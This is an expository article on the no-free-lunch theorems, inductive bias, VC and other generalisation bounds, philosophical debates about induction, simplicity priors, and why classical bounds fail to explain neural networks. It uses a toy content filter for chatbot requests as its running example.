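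The bad distribution depends on the learner. In the toy case, the worst labelling is 100 for the watch-list learner, 111 for the constant learner and 011 for the worst-fit learner. Another learner can succeed where a given one fails, such as one that ignores the data and always returns the correct function. For a less trivial example, suppose the company has a list of 1,000 functions, fixed in advance, that includes the perfect one. A function with a true risk above 1/8 makes no errors on 80 examples with probability at most (7/8)⁸⁰, or about 1 in 43,000. By the union bound, the probability that at least one such function on the list makes no errors is at most about 2.3%. So with 80 examples, a learner that picks any function from the list with no training errors has a risk of at most 1/8 with more than 97% confidence. This guarantee is possible because the list excluded nearly every function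 in advance.

### Why a guarantee needs a restricted class

The class of all functions on an infinite set of inputs can label any finite set of them in every possible way. Its VC dimension is therefore infinite, so no learner can PAC learn it. A learner can be guaranteed a risk close to the best in a class for every distribution only if the class is smaller than this one.

A finite set of inputs has the same problem in practice. The class of all functions on a finite set X has VC dimension |X|. With 20 yes-or-no facts in place of three, there are 1,048,576 possible requests, and the theorem applies to every sample of up to 524,288 examples. Sutherland states the theorem for any class whose VC dimension is at least 2n, where n is the number of examples, so restricting the class helps only if it brings the VC dimension below 2n. For larger samples, Sutherland proves that there is a distribution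 for which some function in the class is perfect, but the learner's risk still exceeds (d − 1)/(32n) with probability at least 1/100, where d is the VC dimension. For the nine-number filter, with d = 10 and 10,000 examples, that bound is only 0.003%.

VC bounds can hold for every distribution even though Wolpert's average is one half for every learner, because a VC bound limits the generalisation gap and does not guarantee a low risk. Suppose a coin toss decides the label of every possible text, and the company fits a threshold on its harm score to 10,000 different requests. By Hoeffding's inequality, a fixed labelling of those requests has a training error of 40% or less with probability at most exp(−200). Thresholds can produce only 10,001 labellings, so the chance that any of them has an error this low is below 1 in 10⁸⁰. The best threshold will have a training error close to 50%, and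 the bound will correctly predict a similar error on new requests.

Wolpert nevertheless shows that a low training error, a small VC dimension and a large sample do not together imply that the off-training-set error is probably small. In the coin-toss world, a threshold that fit the sample well by luck would still be wrong on half of all new texts. The bound is consistent with this case because such samples are extremely rare. Once the company has observed a low training error, the probability that it was luck also depends on how common learnable problems were to begin with, which the bound does not take into account.

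### What counts as an inductive bias

In 1980, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell used the word "bias" for what a learner needs besides data. His definition, which Gordon and desJardins quote, covers anything that leads a learner to prefer one generalisation to another, apart from "strict consistency with the instances". The term does not imply prejudice or error, and people now usually say "inductive bias" to distinguish it from other meanings.

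Mitchell argued that learners need bias by imagining one without any. This learner keeps every function that agrees with the data and has no reason to prefer one to another. In the toy case, it keeps eight labellings. For each unseen request, four of them assign the label "harmful" and four assign "harmless", so the learner has no basis for an answer. If a reviewer labels a sixth request, four labellings remain, and they split two against two on each request still unlabelled. Each new example determines only its own label, so an unbiased learner can only repeat the labels it has already seen.

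A hypothesis class is a hard restriction, because the learner cannot choose a function outside it, whatever the data. The watch-list learner, for example, considers only rules based on one fact. Suppose a reviewer now labels the long request from a new account without a watch-list word as "harmful". No single-fact rule fits all six examples. The learner keeps its watch-list rule, with one training error, and would keep it however many times that request came back with the same label, as long as the other requests came back equally often.

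A soft preference ranks functions without excluding any. A learner might consider all 256 labellings and, among those that fit the data, choose the one with the shortest description in terms of the three facts, using "and", "or" and "not". After five examples it also picks the watch-list rule. After the sixth it switches to a longer rule, which blocks requests that contain a watch-list word or are both long and from a new account. Structural risk minimisation has a soft preference too, because the company lists its classes in order and a function from a richer class must have a lower training error to be chosen. A learner with a soft preference needs more data when the true function is far down its ranking.

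Designers often introduce biases without writing down a class or a ranking. Some come from the architecture, the fixed plan of a model's calculations. A convolutional network, a common design for images, applies the same small set of weights at every position, so if it learns to detect a pattern in one corner, it will also detect it in the others.

The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, adds another bias when many settings fit the data equally well. Suppose a model multiplies two numbers by two weights and adds the results, and its only training example is the input (1, 2) with the answer 5. The weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest, which here is always a multiple of the input. It therefore ends at (1, 2) if it starts from (0, 0), and at (5, 0) if it starts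 from (4, −2). For the new input (1, 0), the first model predicts 1 and the second predicts 5, even though the data and the class of models are the same.

Data can also introduce a bias, even though Mitchell's definition excludes consistency with the examples. The company chooses how to encode each request before the learner receives it. It may add reworded copies of its examples with the same labels, which pushes the filter towards treating rewordings alike. It may also start from a model trained on general text, so that the earlier data affect how the model generalises from the company's few thousand labels.

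These sources of bias matter for neural networks because a large enough network can approximate any continuous function, so it can represent a good filter along with countless bad ones that fit the same examples. Any explanation of why training finds a good one has to involve some preference in the network or its training, and researchers can measure those preferences in experiments.

### Which bias is right?

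The no-free-lunch theorems show that a learner needs a bias, but not which one. A popular bias is to choose the simplest function that fits the data. *Limitations*, a section of an online textbook on artificial intelligence, uses a re-encoding of three yes-or-no variables to show that simplicity depends on the language in which the data and the functions are written.

The same re-encoding has a striking effect on the toy filter. Replace the three facts about a request with three others:

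- a: an odd number of the original facts are true.
- b: exactly one of "watch-list word" and "new account" is true.
- c: exactly one of "new account" and "long" is true.

The new terms lose no information, because each of the eight requests has its own combination of a, b and c. In these terms, the watch-list rule becomes "a or c, but not both", which takes four mentions of a fact to write with "and", "or" and "not". The rule "b, and not both a and c" also fits all five examples but takes only three mentions, and no other rule that fits is as short. On the unseen requests it predicts 100, while the watch-list rule predicts 011. So two learners with the same five examples and the same preference for short rules disagree about every unseen request because they use different vocabularies.

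Each vocabulary looks contrived when written in terms of the other. In the second vocabulary, for instance, "new account" becomes "an odd number of a, b and c are true". *Limitations* argues that human language has evolved to be useful, and that people usually represent data in ways that make a preference for simplicity work. Some learning algorithms do well on images stored as grids of pixels but might fail on the same images in a format designed for gradual download. This is a reason to trust familiar vocabularies, but it is based on experience of the world, not on mathematics.

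Sutherland observes that the VC dimension measures how varied the functions in a class are as a group, and cannot identify a simple function. Suppose we reverse the answers of all the nine-number filters on every request with an odd number of letters. The new class can still label exactly the same sets of requests in every possible way, since reversing fixed positions only rearranges the list of labellings. Its VC dimension is still 10 and its margin with 10,000 examples is still 0.29, so the bound is the same for the sensible class and its scrambled copy.

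The company can usually tell the two classes apart by trying both, because the scrambled class will almost certainly have a much higher training error. In Sutherland's view, people know from experience that some classes tend to work better than others, even though each learner fails on some distribution. But this kind of test compares biases only on inputs that appear. If the three unseen requests never appear in the stream the company draws its data from, the watch-list rule and its rival will both score perfectly in training and on every fresh test set. They will still give opposite answers the first time a user with a new account sends a long request.

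## Does the no-free-lunch theorem make all learning algorithms equally unjustified?

Most people would trust the watch-list rule over its rival, though both fit the same five examples. A sceptic can ask what justifies this preference. If every learner has the same average error on unseen inputs, a learner that picks the rule with the fewest training errors seems no better justified than one that picks the rule with the most. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that some philosophers have read Wolpert's theorem as a radical version of David Hume's scepticism about induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones.

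Hume argued that neither logic nor experience can justify induction. Logic cannot rule out a world in which past patterns suddenly stop, because such a world involves no contradiction. The argument from experience, that induction has worked so far and so will go on working, is itself an induction. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz's *In Search for Optimal Methods* (2023) repeats Wesley Salmon's example of how little this circular argument is worth. Someone who always predicts the opposite of past patterns can reason that the method has failed so far and will therefore, by its own standard, succeed from now on.

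A mathematical theorem can support only the part of Hume's argument that concerns logic. The sceptical conclusion also requires showing that experience is no help. Sterkenburg and Grünwald find such a step in Wolpert's 1996 paper, where he leaves an algorithm's users to prove that the world suits it.

### What the uniform weighting assumes

The tie between learners depends on giving every labelling the same weight, which amounts to tossing a fair coin for each label. Past labels therefore have no bearing on the next one:

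P(next request is harmful | k of the first n were harmful) = 1/2, for every k and n.

If all possible sequences of harmful and harmless requests are weighted equally, then even after a million harmful requests in a row, the odds that the next one is harmful are still even. *Meta-Induction* (Schurz, 2020) describes Wolpert's theorem as a generalisation of this result, which goes back to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap.

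Other weightings look just as neutral but have very different consequences. If we give equal weight to each possible number of harmful requests, rather than to each sequence of labels, then after k harmful requests out of n, the probability that the next one is harmful is (k + 1)/(n + 2). This is Laplace's formula, and it gives 92% after ten harmful requests out of ten. So the uniform weighting over sequences, under which all learners tie, is a strong assumption about the world. Rao, Gordon and Spears, whom Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, called it the definition of "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

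Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, denies relying on this assumption. He points out that the algorithms also tie if we average over all possible distributions over labellings instead of over the labellings themselves. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that this is the same uniform weighting, applied to distributions instead of labellings. He gives the example of a single event whose probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so that its average probability is one half.

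Schurz's conclusion holds, although the illustration is too simple for sequences. Averaging over coins of unknown bias gives Laplace's formula, under which past flips affect the prediction for the next one. Wolpert instead averages over every distribution on labellings. By symmetry, this average favours no labelling over another, so past labels carry no information about unseen ones.

Logic alone cannot rule out a uniformly random universe, so it cannot prove that one learner will do better than another on unseen inputs. The stronger claim that all learners are equally good requires a reason to weight all possible problems equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think Wolpert needs to give that reason and has not. Even without equal weighting, the textbook theorem still shows that every learner fails on some problem that another learner solves.

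Lauc (2018), in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, argues that the theorems correspond to Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" rather than to Hume's earlier puzzle. Goodman pointed out that even someone who accepts that the future will resemble the past must still choose in which respects. The toy filter illustrates this, since its two vocabularies extend the same five examples differently.

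### Justifying a method relative to a model

Wolpert treats a learning algorithm as a function from data to a rule. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply to the sceptic that this omits another input to many standard methods, a model containing the user's assumptions about the problem. Empirical risk minimisation needs a hypothesis class, and a Bayesian method needs a prior, the probabilities that the user assigns to the possible rules before seeing the data. Neither method has a defined output without its model, so we should ask how well it does with whatever model it receives.

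When empirical risk minimisation chooses among k functions using n i.i.d. examples, the expected true risk of the chosen function is at most √(ln k / (2n)) above the lowest in the class. With 1,000 filters and 10,000 examples, that is 1.9 percentage points. By the same argument, a learner that maximises training error has an expected risk within 1.9 points of the highest in the class. If the best filter has a risk of 5% and the worst 60%, the minimiser's expected risk is at most 6.9% and the maximiser's is at least 58.1%.

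A similar result applies to cross-validation, which does no better than its opposite in Wolpert's best-known example. In a simplified version, a researcher trains m methods on half of n examples and keeps the one with the fewest errors on the other half. The expected risk of the chosen method is at most √(ln m / n) above that of the best method. If the researcher instead keeps the method with the most errors, the expected risk approaches that of the worst method as n grows.

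These guarantees are consistent with Wolpert's theorem. In the coin-toss world, the best and worst filters in the class are almost equally bad, so it makes little difference which one a method finds.

One objection is that minimising training error already assumes that the evidence is not misleading. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree, but point out that this assumption follows from the i.i.d. assumption, which is part of the problem's setup. Their reply answers the charge that the method is arbitrary, but the i.i.d. assumption still needs support.

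They also draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober's criticism of Hume. Hume thought that all inductions rely on one principle, the uniformity of nature. Sober objects that every induction needs some assumption, but they need not all share the same one. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, a draft from December 2025, adapts John Norton's example of a chemist who finds that a sample of a salt has a certain crystal form. The chemist infers that other samples will have it too, on the principle that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form. Chemists can test this claim about crystals without defending a claim about the whole universe.

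Testing these assumptions, however, relies on further assumptions, which need testing in turn, with no obvious end. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this and conclude that the question soon stops being about machine learning and becomes Hume's original problem of induction. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) similarly argues that the theorems may not apply under reasonable assumptions, but that the choice of assumptions still needs to be justified.

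This reply works well against the claim that all algorithms are *equally* unjustified, but it is less helpful for neural networks, where the method and the model are hard to separate. In a classical application, the user picks a hypothesis class and can defend that choice. In modern deep learning, according to Sterkenburg, the inductive bias seems to come from the optimiser as well as the architecture, so nobody has written down an assumption that the user could defend.

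### Following the methods that have worked

Schurz tries to answer Hume more directly. He grants that nobody can prove in advance that induction is reliable, since in some possible worlds every method fails. He aims instead for optimality, which means doing about as well as the best available method, however bad that is. Hans Reichenbach had attempted this for ordinary induction, but could not rule out that a clairvoyant would do better. Schurz therefore proposes meta-induction, which applies induction to methods instead of events, so that someone using it would follow the clairvoyant if the clairvoyant had the best record.

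In each round, m methods predict the next event with a number between 0 and 1. The meta-inductivist combines their predictions into one, and then the outcome is revealed. The simplest approach is to copy the method with the best record so far, but this can fail in every round. Suppose two methods always disagree, and whichever one the meta-inductivist copies is wrong in that round. The meta-inductivist is then never right, even though each method is right half the time, because a method loses its lead when it is copied.

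Schurz's preferred version predicts a weighted average. After n rounds, a method with total score S gets a weight proportional to exp(ηS), with η = √(8 ln(m)/(n + 1)). With the two filters, this average moves towards one half, so it does about as well as either of them in the long run. The general guarantee is that

best method's average score − meta-inductivist's average score ≤ 1.77 √(ln(m)/n).

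This holds for every sequence of events, with no prior and no i.i.d. assumption. It does require a convex loss, meaning that the loss of an averaged prediction is never more than the average of the separate predictions' losses. With ten methods, the possible shortfall is 27 percentage points after 100 rounds and 2.7 after 10,000.

Schurz then uses this result to justify ordinary induction. Under meta-induction, we should keep using inductive methods to the extent that they have the best record among those available. He considers this step non-circular because the case for meta-induction is purely mathematical.

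Wolpert accepts the mathematics but thinks it justifies much less. The no-free-lunch theorems compare learners in isolation, whereas a meta-inductivist watches other learners, so its errors are correlated with theirs. The theorems do not rule out the "free lunches" that such correlations allow. He adds that scientists consider only a few theories at a time and revise them infrequently, so the guarantees are weak for real science. Wolpert also describes an opponent that does the reverse of meta-induction. For every prior under which meta-induction does well, there is another under which the opponent does equally well.

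Schurz answers that this tie holds only if the meta-inductivist cannot see the opponent's predictions. A meta-inductivist who can see them can follow the opponent whenever it does best. He also points out that the uniform weighting gives a total probability of zero to the infinite sequences in which meta-induction beats the methods it dominates. There are uncountably many of these sequences, and they are the worlds in which intelligent prediction has a chance of success. His case is weaker over a finite period. He concedes that the uniform average is still a tie for yes-or-no events when the loss equals the distance between prediction and outcome. Meta-induction's advantage is then that it does well in regular worlds and avoids heavy losses in irregular ones, though with a small shortfall.

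Schurz's theorem gives a reason, without assuming anything about the world, to prefer one way of combining methods, but the theorem's value depends on which methods are available. Over n rounds of yes-or-no events there are 2ⁿ possible lists of predictions, and one of them is perfect. If the meta-inductivist tried to follow all of them, ln(m)/n would equal ln 2 and the theorem would guarantee only a shortfall of at most 1.47, which is useless because scores run from 0 to 1. The meta-inductivist must therefore leave out nearly all of the lists, and choosing which to keep is an inductive bias too. The guarantee also requires the meta-inductivist to learn the right answer after every round, so it doesn't cover a company that trains a filter once and runs it on requests that nobody labels.

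### Simplicity as a prior

Even if every learner needs a bias, is there a single bias that suits most of the problems people meet? The usual candidate is a preference for simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a bit string x is the length in bits of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs x. A million 1s have a low complexity, because a short loop prints them. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because there is usually no much shorter way to specify them than to list them.

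Most strings, like the coin flips, can't be compressed much, because there are too few short programs to describe them all. At most a fraction 2¹⁻ᵏ of all n-bit strings have a program at least k bits shorter than the string. For k = 10 that is 1 in 512, and for k = 100 it is less than 1 in 10²⁹. A uniform weighting therefore gives almost all the weight to labellings without a short description. No algorithm can compute K in general, but the combined length of a compressed file and its decompression program is an upper limit.

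In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that favours short descriptions. In its simplest form, a hypothesis whose shortest description has L bits gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ. No description can be the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from summing to more than 1. If two rules fit the data perfectly and take 20 and 30 bits to describe, the shorter one is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as probable. After a million 1s, this prior favours another 1, because the description of a rule that switches to 0 must also include when to switch. The same weights lead to generalisation bounds based on description length.

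The complexity of a string depends on the language used to describe it. A program written in one general-purpose language also runs in another if we put an interpreter in front of it, so the string's complexities in the two languages differ by at most a constant c, however long the string is. The choice of language hardly matters when the data are much longer than c. When descriptions are short, it can determine which hypothesis gets more weight, because a constant of 1,000 bits can change a hypothesis's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The toy filter's rules are this short, so Solomonoff's prior may favour the watch-list rule in one language and its rival in another.

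### Are real problems simple?

Solomonoff's prior also performs the same as every other method when all problems are weighted equally, so it is a good choice only if real problems tend to be simple. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that they do, and that neural networks are also biased towards simplicity.

They first used an ordinary compression program, bzip2, on a collection of Amazon reviews and a collection of recorded speech. The sizes below include the decompression program:

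| Dataset | Compressed | Compressed after random shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Review Full (text) | 393.2 MB | 836.7 MB |
| LibriSpeech (audio) | 8.36 GB | 9.69 GB |

If the review data were uniformly random, the probability of compressing them this far would have more than a billion zeros after the decimal point. The shuffled copies show that much of the saving comes from the order of the data, not from a wasteful file format. The choice of programming language cannot explain the saving either, since an interpreter is tiny compared with the 443 MB difference for the reviews.

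Those figures concern inputs, but the no-free-lunch theorems concern labels, which a trained classifier can also compress. If it gives the correct label a probability p, an efficient code needs about log₂(1/p) bits to record that label. Suppose 100,000 requests are half harmful and half harmless. Listing their labels directly takes 100,000 bits. A filter that is right on 95% of them, and always gives its answer a probability of 95%, reduces this to about 28,600 bits. If the filter itself takes 20,000 bits to describe, the total is still less than half of the original. Goldblum and colleagues found such savings on most of the tabular datasets they tried and on two standard image datasets. Conversely, they proved that if the labels are uniformly random and the dataset is large enough, almost certainly no classifier of limited size can fit them appreciably better than guessing.

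Goldblum and colleagues tested convolutional networks outside their usual domain. They took tables on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each row into an image with one pixel per feature, and trained a small network on these images. The images had none of the local patterns that such networks are designed to detect. The networks still performed well, and a bound based on description length came close to their test error. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that simplicity explains nearly all of this success. But their procedure let training adjust at most 2,000 combinations of the weights and then rounded the results, so it imposed some of that simplicity. The result shows that simple functions can solve these problems, but it is weaker evidence about which functions an unrestricted network would tend to learn.

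The tests on language models measured preferences directly, using the probabilities that GPT-3, a family of OpenAI models from 2020, assigned to number sequences generated by short formulas. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The average probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for a sequence grew longer, and the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences more probability than a much smaller one did. However, GPT-3 was trained on a great deal of human text and could have learned the preference for simple sequences from that text.

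Goldblum and colleagues therefore also tested GPT-2, an earlier model, with random weights and no training. They generated 100,000 sequences of 100 binary symbols from each version and compared their complexity with that of uniformly random sequences:

| Source of the sequences | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 98.36 |
| GPT-2, untrained (three sizes) | 97.99 to 98.00 |
| GPT-2 base, trained | 60.81 |
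| GPT-2 medium, trained | 48.41 |
| GPT-2 large, trained | 46.34 |

The untrained models' preference for simplicity is statistically beyond doubt, but it lowers the average by only about 0.4%, whereas training lowers it by 38% to 53%. So the architecture is slightly biased towards simplicity before training, but most of the trained models' preference comes from the text they learned from. For these models, the experiment is better evidence that human text is simple than that networks inherently prefer simplicity.

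A further experiment addressed the belief that each problem needs its own specialised learner. GoogLeNet is a small image network that does well on small datasets, while ViT-B/16 is a larger one that needs more data. Goldblum and colleagues averaged the outputs of the two, with a penalty for relying on the larger network:

| Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 (small) | CIFAR-100 (small) | ImageNet (large) |
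|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| Combination | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |

The combination matched the better network on two datasets and came within about three points on the third. So a flexible learner with a mild preference for the simpler option can do well on problems of very different sizes. But three image datasets are a small sample of possible problems, and networks do not favour every simple function. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the type of network behind GPT and ViT, do a limited amount of computation per input and fail on some problems that have a short recursive solution.

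This evidence explains well why a few kinds of network work on so many of the problems people pose. Those problems are far from uniformly random and share a kind of structure that the networks can exploit. People also tend to collect data where they expect to find a pattern, so the datasets are not a fair sample of all possible problems. This bias matters little to someone whose next problem will resemble earlier ones.

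None of this follows from logic alone. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove mathematical facts about the distribution of real-world datasets, and that their findings may not hold for all datasets and models. Expecting the next dataset to be compressible because earlier ones were is an induction, and Hume's question applies to it as much as to any other. A company that relies on the simplicity bias, like a chemist who relies on a well-tested principle about crystals, has good evidence from past cases but no proof that the next case will be like them.

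## Why do classical bounds fail to explain neural networks?

The VC bound depends on the capacity of the whole class of functions a model can represent, regardless of which functions the learning algorithm tends to produce. For neural networks, this capacity is so large that the bound becomes useless.

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units. In a ReLU network, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, and zero otherwise. Bartlett, Harvey, Liaw and Mehrabian proved in 2019 that a ReLU network with W weights in L layers has a VC dimension of at most a constant times W·L·log W, and that some networks come close to this limit.

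A construction from Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, shows how few weights a network needs to shatter a large sample. It uses two layers:

f(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ · max(a·x − bⱼ, 0).

1. Choose a so that a·x is different for each of the n inputs, and sort the inputs by this value.
2. Place b₁ just below the first value, b₂ between the first and the second, and so on. The j-th unit then outputs zero for every input before the j-th.
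3. Set the weights in order. The first weight gives the first input any output we like. The second corrects the output for the second input without affecting the first, and so on to the end.

A network can fit any two-way labelling of n distinct inputs with 2n weights plus one for each number in an input. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Zhang and colleagues cropped each picture to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, which makes 2,352 numbers. A network with 202,352 weights can therefore fit any two-way labelling of 100,000 such pictures, twice as many as the training set contains. Networks for this task often have more than a million weights.

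Once the VC dimension reaches 2n, the class can produce all 2²ⁿ labellings of 2n inputs, and the margin in the VC bound is

√( (8/n) · ln(4 · 2²ⁿ / δ) ) = √( 16 ln 2 + (8/n) · ln(4/δ) ) ≈ 3.33

for n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05. A network with no training errors thus has a guaranteed error rate of at most 333%. Making the network larger does not change this number, because no class can produce more than 2²ⁿ labellings. Collecting more data would eventually help, but not at any realistic scale. For a class with a VC dimension of 1.65 million, the explicit bound from earlier needs about 265 million examples before the margin falls below 1. Bazinet and colleagues describe VC bounds for deep networks as either intractable or vacuous.

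### Networks that fit random labels

A rich class might still behave modestly on real photographs, in which case Rademacher complexity, which depends on the sample, would give a better bound. Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to measuring it. They trained several standard networks on CIFAR-10, then trained them again on a copy in which they had replaced every label with a random one. They kept the same architectures, optimiser and settings. These are the results without any explicit regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage overfitting:

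| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

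The networks learned the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. They also fit pictures made of random pixels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fit the whole training set, but their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, towards the 90% expected from guessing. On ImageNet, with nearly 1.3 million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels.

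Any bound on the generalisation gap that depends only on the network's class, the images and the sample size is the same for the true and random labels, because none of these changed between the two runs. With random labels, the small Inception network has a gap of about 90 percentage points, so a valid bound must be at least that large. The bound is therefore at least 90 points for the true labels too, which is too large to explain the actual gap of about 14.

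Rademacher complexity must be close to 1 for these networks, so it can't distinguish the two runs. Uniform stability measures how much replacing one training example can change the trained model's loss in the worst case. It is a property of the training algorithm and not of the labels, so it can't distinguish them either.

Zhang and colleagues switched regularisers on and off to test whether regularisation shrinks the class of functions that training actually uses. The small Inception network generalised well without regularisers, reaching 85.75% test accuracy, and random cropping of the pictures and a penalty on large weights raised this only to 89.05%. Regularisers did not reliably prevent memorisation either. The ImageNet network still fit 91% of its random labels with two regularisers on, though AlexNet failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10 once it had the penalty on large weights.

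This is consistent with the VC theorem. Its bound must hold for every distribution, including one with random labels, where the networks do fail to generalise. Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found a precise formal measure "under which these enormous models are simple".

### How a model can fit noise and still predict well

A model can fit the noise in its training data and still predict well, which researchers call "benign overfitting". Even a small linear model can do this, although textbooks have long warned that a model with no training error on noisy data has probably overfit and will predict badly.

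Suppose each request to the chatbot has one useful feature, s, which is +1 if it contains a watch-list word and −1 if it doesn't. The correct label, +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless, always equals s. Every possible text also has a private feature that is 1 for that text and 0 for all others. The model computes w·s plus the text's private weight v, and blocks the request if the total is positive. It can fit any labels because it can store each one in a private weight.

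The company trains it on ten different requests, two of which the reviewers have mislabelled. To fit all ten labels exactly, the private weight must have size 1 − w for each of the eight correct examples and 1 + w for each of the two wrong ones (for w between −1 and 1). The sum of all the squared weights is then

w² + 8(1 − w)² + 2(1 + w)²,

which is smallest at w = 6/11. The following three solutions all have zero training error:

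| Solution | w | Sum of squared weights | Result on new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights | 6/11 | 6.7 | always right |
| Pure memorisation | 0 | 10 | no prediction |
| Reversed rule | −1 | 33 | always wrong |

A new text has a private weight of zero, so only w·s matters, and any positive w gives the right answer. The model has stored the reviewers' two mistakes where they affect nothing else. Gradient descent started from zero ends at the solution with the smallest weights, as in the earlier example with two weights. In 2020, Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler worked out when linear regression can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well. Roughly, the inputs must vary in many more unimportant directions than there are examples, so that the noise spreads thinly over them.

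The effect also appears on real data. Zhang and colleagues fit the MNIST digits exactly with a kernel model, which is linear in a fixed set of features. They chose the solution with the smallest weights and got a test error of 1.2% with no regularisation. However, the size of the weights doesn't fully explain how well a model generalises. When they applied a wavelet transform to the images before fitting, the size of the weights rose from about 220 to 390, but the test error halved to 0.6%.

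In 2019, Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal drew wide attention to a related effect called double descent. As a model gets larger, its test error first falls and then rises, as the classical trade-off between approximation and estimation error suggests. The error peaks near the size at which the model is just large enough to fit the training data exactly, then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

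A standard calculation for linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Let the labels be pure noise with variance 1, and let the model have d independent, normally distributed features with variance 1. If several solutions fit equally well, take the one with the smallest weights. The average extra squared error on new inputs is

- d/(n − d − 1) if d is less than n − 1, and
- n/(d − n − 1) if d is greater than n + 1.

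With 100 examples, this is about 1.0 for 50 features, 98 for 98 features, 1.0 for 200 and 0.11 for 1,000. When there are about as many features as examples, the model has almost no choice of solution and needs huge weights to fit every noisy label. With many more features, it can fit the same labels with small weights. The calculation leaves out any real pattern in the labels. Useless extra features would also dilute that pattern, so a larger model is not always better.

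### Counting only the functions that training reaches

If gradient descent finds only well-behaved solutions, a bound that covers the whole function class is looser than necessary. The natural fix is to require uniform convergence only over the functions that training produces on typical samples. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) shows that even these narrower bounds can be nearly vacuous.

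In their main example, each input has two parts, a signal that determines the label and a high-dimensional vector of random Gaussian noise. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and learns by gradient descent. After one step, its weights are proportional to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. We can choose the scales so that the signal adds 4 to the score for the right answer on every input, while the noise adds a further 32 on each training input. With enough dimensions, the noise vectors of different inputs are nearly at right angles, so the noise adds almost nothing on a new input. The score for the right answer is therefore about 36 on training examples and about 4 on new ones. The classifier labels practically all examples of both kinds correctly, so its generalisation gap is close to zero.

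Reversing the sign of every noise vector in the training sample, while keeping the signals and labels, gives a mirrored sample that was exactly as likely as the original. The same classifier scores about 4 − 32 = −28 on the mirrored examples, so it gets every one wrong, though its true risk is still close to zero.

Uniform convergence requires a single bound on the gap between empirical and true risk. On a typical sample, this bound must hold for every function that training could have produced from some other typical sample. One such function is the classifier trained on the mirror image of the sample. It misclassifies every point in the sample but has a true risk near zero, so the bound must be close to 1. The bound is therefore nearly vacuous, even though every classifier in the set generalises almost perfectly.

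This argument applies to a specially built distribution and a linear model. It also relies on uniform convergence in both directions. The mirrored sample makes a good classifier look bad rather than a bad one look good, so the argument does not by itself rule out a one-sided upper bound on true risk. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux and Marcus, 2026) reports that recent work has obtained non-vacuous bounds by considering only the region of weights that training visits. These bounds let the set of functions depend on the sample and combine this with PAC-Bayes methods or stability assumptions.

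### The search for a better measure of complexity

By the late 2010s, researchers had proposed dozens of quantities to replace the VC dimension. Most bounds built on them were vacuous for real networks, but a vacuous bound might still correctly rank networks by how well they generalise. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 such measures. They varied seven settings, such as depth, width, learning rate and optimiser, with three values for each, and trained a network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. They stopped each run at the same training loss because otherwise the loss alone could predict the generalisation gap.

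They scored each measure by its rank correlation with the generalisation gap. This is the share of pairs of networks that the measure puts in the right order, minus the share that it puts in the wrong order:

| Measure | Rank correlation with the gap |
|---|---|
| Bound based on how much each layer can stretch its input (spectral norm) | −0.537 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | −0.263 |
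| VC dimension | −0.251 |
| Sharpness, adjusted for the size of the weights | 0.484 |
| The true gap with a small random error added | 0.714 |

The spectral-norm bound ranked about 77% of pairs of networks in the wrong order. VC dimension was also negatively correlated with the generalisation gap, mainly because deeper networks had smaller gaps. The best predictor was sharpness, which is high if a small change to the weights is enough to raise the training error to 10%.

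A correlation of this kind can be misleading. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that reflected only a network's depth, and was otherwise random, would score 0.362. They therefore also varied one setting at a time and averaged the resulting correlations. On that test the depth-only measure scored 0.11 and sharpness scored 0.516. But averages can hide total failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) re-examined 24 such measures and found that each had at least one experimental setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change.

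### Can any such measure work everywhere?

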